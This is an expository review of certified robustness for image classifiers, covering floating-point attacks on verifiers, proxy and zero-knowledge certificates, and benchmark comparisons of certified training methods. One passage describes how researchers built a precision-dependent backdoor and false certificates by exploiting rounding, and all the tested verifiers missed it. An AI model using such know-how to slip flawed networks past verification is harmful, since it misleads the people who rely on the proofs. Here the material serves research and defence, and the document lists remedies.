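Most verifiers prove a statement about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after every operation. For example, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such rounding errors to attack Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier. They dimmed each test image until the verifier could only just certify it, so some picture in the box had a margin of almost zero. They then made tiny random changes to that picture until rounding changed the prediction. They tried 64 images on five implementations of convolution and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

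Looser bounds gave some protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its slack was larger than the small remaining margin. Jia and Rinard could still fool CROWN when they could design the network themselves.

Murray found the same pattern with Lipschitz certificates, even though a formally verified program had computed them in exact arithmetic. For three ordinary networks, false certificates appeared only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, and a search at the usual radii found none among the test images. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. The two steps almost exactly cancel in real arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates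 were false. The same change produced at least 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, 7.9% of the total.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a complete backdoor this way. They added neurons to Wong and Kolter's MNIST network that compute sums like the one above and make the network answer wrongly when the result indicates a particular precision or order of addition. One version had 98.11% test accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. All eight verifiers they tested, including MN-BaB and β-CROWN, missed the precision-dependent backdoor and the hardest of the order-dependent ones. DeepZ missed them too. It allows for rounding errors, but this keeps its proof valid only for the ideal network, and the deployed network may compute something else.

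These results matter most when the network comes from someone untrusted. For an honestly trained network at ordinary radii, Murray's search suggests that false certificates are rare, though it cannot rule them out. Verifying at a slightly larger radius is a tempting fix, but Jia and Rinard warn that it guarantees nothing. There are sounder remedies:

- **Rounding outwards.** The verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds computed this way hold for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision and order of operations. On many systems the order varies from run to run, and they know of no verifier that is sound there.
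- **Coarser numbers.** If weights and activations are restricted to a coarse grid, a program can round every result back to the grid and remove the error completely. Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied the robust training of such networks much less.
- **Bounding the error.** Murray computes how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within the radius and requires the margin to exceed that amount as well. For 32-bit networks, the share of test images both certified and correct fell from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST, but from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding errors with a 64-bit run before deployment brought the CIFAR-10 figure back up to 27.52%. Networks that ran in 64-bit arithmetic lost nothing.

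Murray's method covers fully connected networks under the ℓ2 threat model. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN still assumes real arithmetic for both the network and its own calculations.

### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

Some certificates take too much computation to produce for every incoming image. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a quick test that is allowed to be wrong at a limited rate. Their method, ProxC, works as follows:

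1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled images like those the network will receive, and run the expensive certificate on each.
2. Add noise to these images and record the network's confidence in its prediction for each.
3. Choose the lowest confidence threshold at which the test would rarely approve an image without a certificate. The permitted rate includes a correction for attacks.
4. For each new image, add noise once, run the network, and approve the prediction if the confidence exceeds the threshold.

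With the usual setting, the test gives a false approval, meaning it approves a prediction that an attack has changed, on at most 5% of future images on average. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with randomised smoothing at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. Smoothing certified 70.06% of the images and needed 1,950 runs of the network for each certificate. ProxC approved 56.11% with a single run each, and its measured rate of false approvals was 2.29%. Choosing the predicted class takes another 50 runs with either method, so ProxC reduced the total from 2,000 runs to 51.

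The 5% limit is a share of all images, so if the test approves 56% of them, up to 9% of the approvals could be false. The rate can also be higher for a particular class. The guarantee can fail if the data change, whereas a certificate computed for each image still holds. An IBP certificate takes only about two runs of the network, so replacing it with a proxy would save little computation. Replacing branch and bound could save far more. Zargarbashi and colleagues say the method works with any yes-or-no certificate, but their image experiments used only smoothing.

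### Proving a certificate without revealing the weights

A customer or regulator may want proof that a network is robust, while its owner wants to keep the weights secret. A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) apply such proofs to CROWN in a system called PANDA.

The owner first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. The owner then runs CROWN privately, using whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers, and proves that each step follows the rules. Checking a relaxation is easier than finding it. For a ReLU, the owner only has to show that the upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the interval and that the lower line passes through the origin with a slope of 0 or 1.

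The largest ReLU network tested was a fully connected MNIST classifier, in a group of networks with up to 2.9 million parameters. CROWN alone took 0.44 seconds per image, producing the proof took 226 seconds, and checking it took under 10 seconds. These times are for simpler versions of the cryptographic tools, which do not hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the full versions would increase the proving time by a small constant factor.

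The proof covers the whole-number version of the network, so the rounding problem remains for a deployed floating-point version. Zhong and colleagues found only small differences between the two versions in most tests, but they have no guarantee that the differences are always small. They say a concurrent system, Azkaban, provably accounts for the conversion between them but is slower and produces much larger proofs. PANDA also reveals the network's architecture. Its proof concerns only the committed weights, so a customer would need separate evidence that the service runs on them.

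## How much robustness can be proved today, and what does it cost in accuracy?

As of late 2026, the best networks are provably robust on about 65% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 and 40% at 8/255. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the figure is about 31%. These networks make more mistakes on unchanged images than ordinary networks.

Melis and colleagues compared the main methods in June 2026. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy. Every network is a CNN7 except SortNet, which uses sorting neurons.

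| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
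| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |

SortNet leads clearly at 8/255 but does about as well as plain IBP on the other two tests. CC-Dist has the highest standard accuracy on all three tests. MNIST leaves little room for improvement, since the methods tested on it certify between 98.1% and 98.5% of the digits at ε = 0.1, and between 93.4% and 94.0% at ε = 0.3.

The TinyImageNet results are out of date. In August 2026, Kaulen and colleagues retuned MTL-IBP, which uses no teacher, and reached 39.75% standard and 30.67% certified accuracy. The certified accuracy is 2.5 percentage points higher than AD-CERT's, and the standard accuracy is almost the same.

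### What equal tuning changed

Researchers used to compare new methods with the published figures for older ones, even when training schedules, verifiers and time limits differed. For the CTBENCH benchmark, Mao and colleagues retrained six certified methods on CNN7, tuned each one, and checked every network with the same verifier. They found that the published settings often led to overfitting, so they strengthened a penalty on large weights until accuracy on the training and validation images roughly matched.

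The next table gives certified accuracies before and after this work, and MTL-IBP's lead over IBP.

| Test set and radius | IBP, published / retuned | MTL-IBP, published / retuned | Lead, published / retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% / 93.80% | 93.62% / 93.90% | 0.52 / 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% / 55.99% | 63.24% / 64.41% | 10.39 / 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% / 35.28% | 35.44% / 35.41% | 0.47 / 0.13 |
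| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% / 19.82% | 26.09% / 27.73% | 8.22 / 7.91 |

At the larger radii, most of the newer method's advantage disappeared. At the smaller ones, most of it survived.

The retrained networks tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at 0.3, none of the six could be certified on 452 of the 10,000 test digits, and all six were certified on 9,180. If the networks failed independently, the expected counts would be almost zero and 6,816. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically hard, and that training might work better if it introduced images in order of difficulty.

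They also found that switching off ReLUs is less harmful than earlier work had suggested. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1, MTL-IBP and TAPS switched off more ReLUs than IBP did, yet had higher standard and certified accuracy. Certified training improved robustness to blur, noise and pixelation, but did poorly when the brightness or contrast of the whole image changed.

Retuning CROWN-IBP raised its certified accuracy at 2/255 from 53.97% to 57.11% but lowered its standard accuracy from 71.52% to 67.60%. Whether the retuned network is better depends on how much one values each kind of accuracy.

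### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare methods by their Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network found for that method matches or beats it on both accuracies and is strictly better on one. They searched for these networks as follows:

1. Train a CNN7 with trial settings, then measure its standard accuracy and the certified accuracy that fast, incomplete verifiers can prove.
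2. Fit a statistical model to each accuracy, which predicts the results of untried settings and how uncertain those predictions are.
3. Next, try the settings expected to push the front outwards the most.
4. Stop after 100 trials, repeat the search with two more random seeds, and pool the results.
5. Run a complete verifier on the networks on the front, skipping near-duplicates, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

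The search covered the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the training radius, the attack and the weights in the loss. It excluded extreme trade-offs, such as networks with standard accuracy below 60% or certified accuracy below 40% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The 300 trials are not many more than the 250 that some of Mao and colleagues' grid searches needed.

Kaulen and colleagues list two points from each front, shown here with the higher certified accuracy first.

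| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99%; 71.40% / 55.54% | 50.98% / 35.35%; 52.59% / 35.09% | 32.12% / 21.60%; 34.24% / 20.79% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94%; 76.78% / 59.86% | 52.47% / 34.41%; 55.11% / 33.77% | 30.82% / 22.20%; 32.38% / 20.71% |
| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44%; 81.96% / 64.11% | 54.93% / 34.96%; 56.06% / 34.26% | 40.61% / 28.86%; 42.10% / 27.42% |
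| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54%; 79.95% / 63.99% | 54.18% / 35.27%; 55.29% / 34.49% | 39.75% / 30.67%; 39.80% / 30.45% |

At the two small radii, SABR is best for standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy, though MTL-IBP's advantage on CIFAR-10 is tiny. SABR gained the most on TinyImageNet, where its certified accuracy had been 20.96% in CTBENCH. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR, which uses no teacher, now comes within half a point of CC-Dist on both measures. Nobody has yet tuned CC-Dist or AD-CERT in this way, so it is unclear how much of their advantage comes from the teacher.

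At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. Kaulen and colleagues report that IBP and CROWN-IBP do best where standard accuracy is high, and SABR and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy is high. But among the points they list, SABR has the highest standard accuracy and plain IBP the highest certified accuracy. The differences are too small to name a winner with confidence.

Much of the improvement came from settings that earlier work had held constant or left out. IBP and CROWN-IBP did better when the loss on unchanged images kept more weight for longer. More epochs of ordinary training at the start helped MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

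The search may have missed some good networks, because fast verifiers do not always rank networks the way a complete verifier does. For the MTL-IBP networks checked, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 2/255.

A more serious problem is that researchers in this field usually choose settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their figures comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held out for validation, the resulting fronts were almost always worse. Training on fewer images may explain part of this drop, but published accuracies probably still overstate how well these networks would do on new images.

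Verification also takes a long time. Certifying AD-CERT's CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 took Melis and colleagues about three days, ten times as long as training it. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the fronts unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using longer time limits to certify a few more images.

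### How much the random seed matters

Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order, so repeating it with a different seed gives a different network. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, changing only the seed, and tried to certify each network on 100 test digits. At ε = 0.007, the certified share averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, while the standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points. For networks that detect frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation of the certified share reached 11.8 points.

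Le and Cao compare these figures with the largest gains reported in eleven papers on certified robustness, which range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and conclude that such gains are probably unconvincing. That conclusion is too strong for networks trained to be certified, because Le and Cao trained theirs with ordinary cross-entropy, which does nothing to keep the bounds tight. They also tested MNIST at radii where the certified share falls steeply, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a slight difference in how far each network can be certified greatly changes the share.

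Certified training gives much more stable results. Mao and colleagues trained each method with three seeds. For IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 0.2 and 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and about 0.2 points on TinyImageNet. The gap of more than eight points between IBP and MTL-IBP at 2/255 is therefore far too large to be explained by the choice of seed.

Many of the smaller differences could be. At 8/255, the five CNN7 methods in the June comparison are within 0.56 points of each other, and averaging over several runs changes their order:

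| Method | Runs | Mean certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| SABR | 3 | 34.97% |
| IBP | 3 | 34.99% |
| CC-Dist | 6 | 35.05% |
| MTL-IBP | 3 | 35.23% |
| AD-CERT | 3 | 35.78% |

CC-Dist drops from second to third because the comparison appears to have used the first of De Palma's six runs, which was better than average. AD-CERT's lead of about half a point may be real, since its three runs had a standard deviation of only 0.15 points, but the other four methods cannot be ranked. At 2/255, Melis and colleagues report no repeated runs, so AD-CERT's half-point lead over CC-Dist is less certain.

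Kaulen and colleagues count a difference as significant if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw across three seeds. This threshold is lenient, because if single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, two runs of the same method will differ by more than that about half the time. They acknowledge that a search that trains each setting only once also tends to select runs that scored well by chance.

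Choosing the best seed may not help on new images either. Le and Cao split their 100 images in half and compared the share of images certified for each network in the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on the Mars images. With only 50 images in each half, the low correlation could be partly due to chance.

### Progress since 2018

On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues' 2018 cascade, a sequence of networks trained on linear bounds, had a reported certified accuracy of 63.59% at 2/255 and a standard accuracy of 64.07%. Certified accuracy treats an image as an error if none of the networks could certify it. The two figures differ by only 0.48 points, so nearly every image counted as correct was also certified.

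Taken at face value, the figures show that certified accuracy at 2/255 has barely improved since then, and nearly all the progress has been in classifying unchanged images correctly. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is only 1.5 points higher, while its standard accuracy is 15 points higher. For CC-Dist, the gains are one point and more than 17 points.

But the cascade's certified accuracy is not a sound bound, so the single ResNet from the same work is a fairer baseline, with 68.28% standard and 53.89% certified accuracy. AD-CERT improves on both figures by about 11 percentage points. Some of the gain in certified accuracy comes from better verification. Wong and colleagues used only their linear bound, while Melis and colleagues ran a complete verifier.

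Progress has been much slower at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues' 2018 IBP network had 49.49% standard and 32.04% certified accuracy, and AD-CERT is only about four points better on each. SortNet's 40.39% certified accuracy dates from 2022. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP-based training has stalled at larger radii and urge researchers to concentrate on them.

### The price of a proof

The fairest way to measure how much accuracy is lost in exchange for a proof is to compare networks with the same architecture. The next table compares AD-CERT's students with their adversarially trained teachers, both as reported by Melis and colleagues, and with the ordinarily trained CNN7s of Mao and colleagues. "Attacked" means accuracy under AutoAttack.

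| Test set and radius | Ordinary, standard | Teacher, standard | Student, standard | Teacher, attacked | Student, attacked | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

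On MNIST, making the network provable barely lowers accuracy, and the student resists attacks slightly better than its teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by 2.6 points, and making the network provable lowers it by another 9.5. Accuracy under attack falls less, by four points.

At 8/255, the student's standard accuracy is almost 20 points below its teacher's. This gap understates the loss, because Melis and colleagues had another adversarially trained CNN7 with higher standard accuracy (78.95%) and higher accuracy under attack (42.48%) than the teacher. The student's standard accuracy is 25 points below that network's. They chose the weaker teacher because it produced slightly better students.

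The loss of accuracy also depends on the method. De Palma's CC-Dist students lost 6.7 points of standard accuracy relative to their teachers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 3.4 points on TinyImageNet. At 8/255, they lost 23 points. On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, standard accuracy fell from 40.30% to 28.17%, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 25.34% to 17.87%.

The gap is much wider when the empirical defence can use a larger network and more data. In 2024, a leading CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard had about 94% standard accuracy and about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. It was a very large residual network trained partly on images from a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was about 38 points above AD-CERT's certified accuracy and about 33 points above SortNet's.

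The need for a proof explains only part of that 38-point gap. About 32 of the points separate the large network from AD-CERT's own teacher, which nobody can certify either. But someone who needs a proof may have to give up those points too, because widening CNN7 did not help IBP training at this radius.
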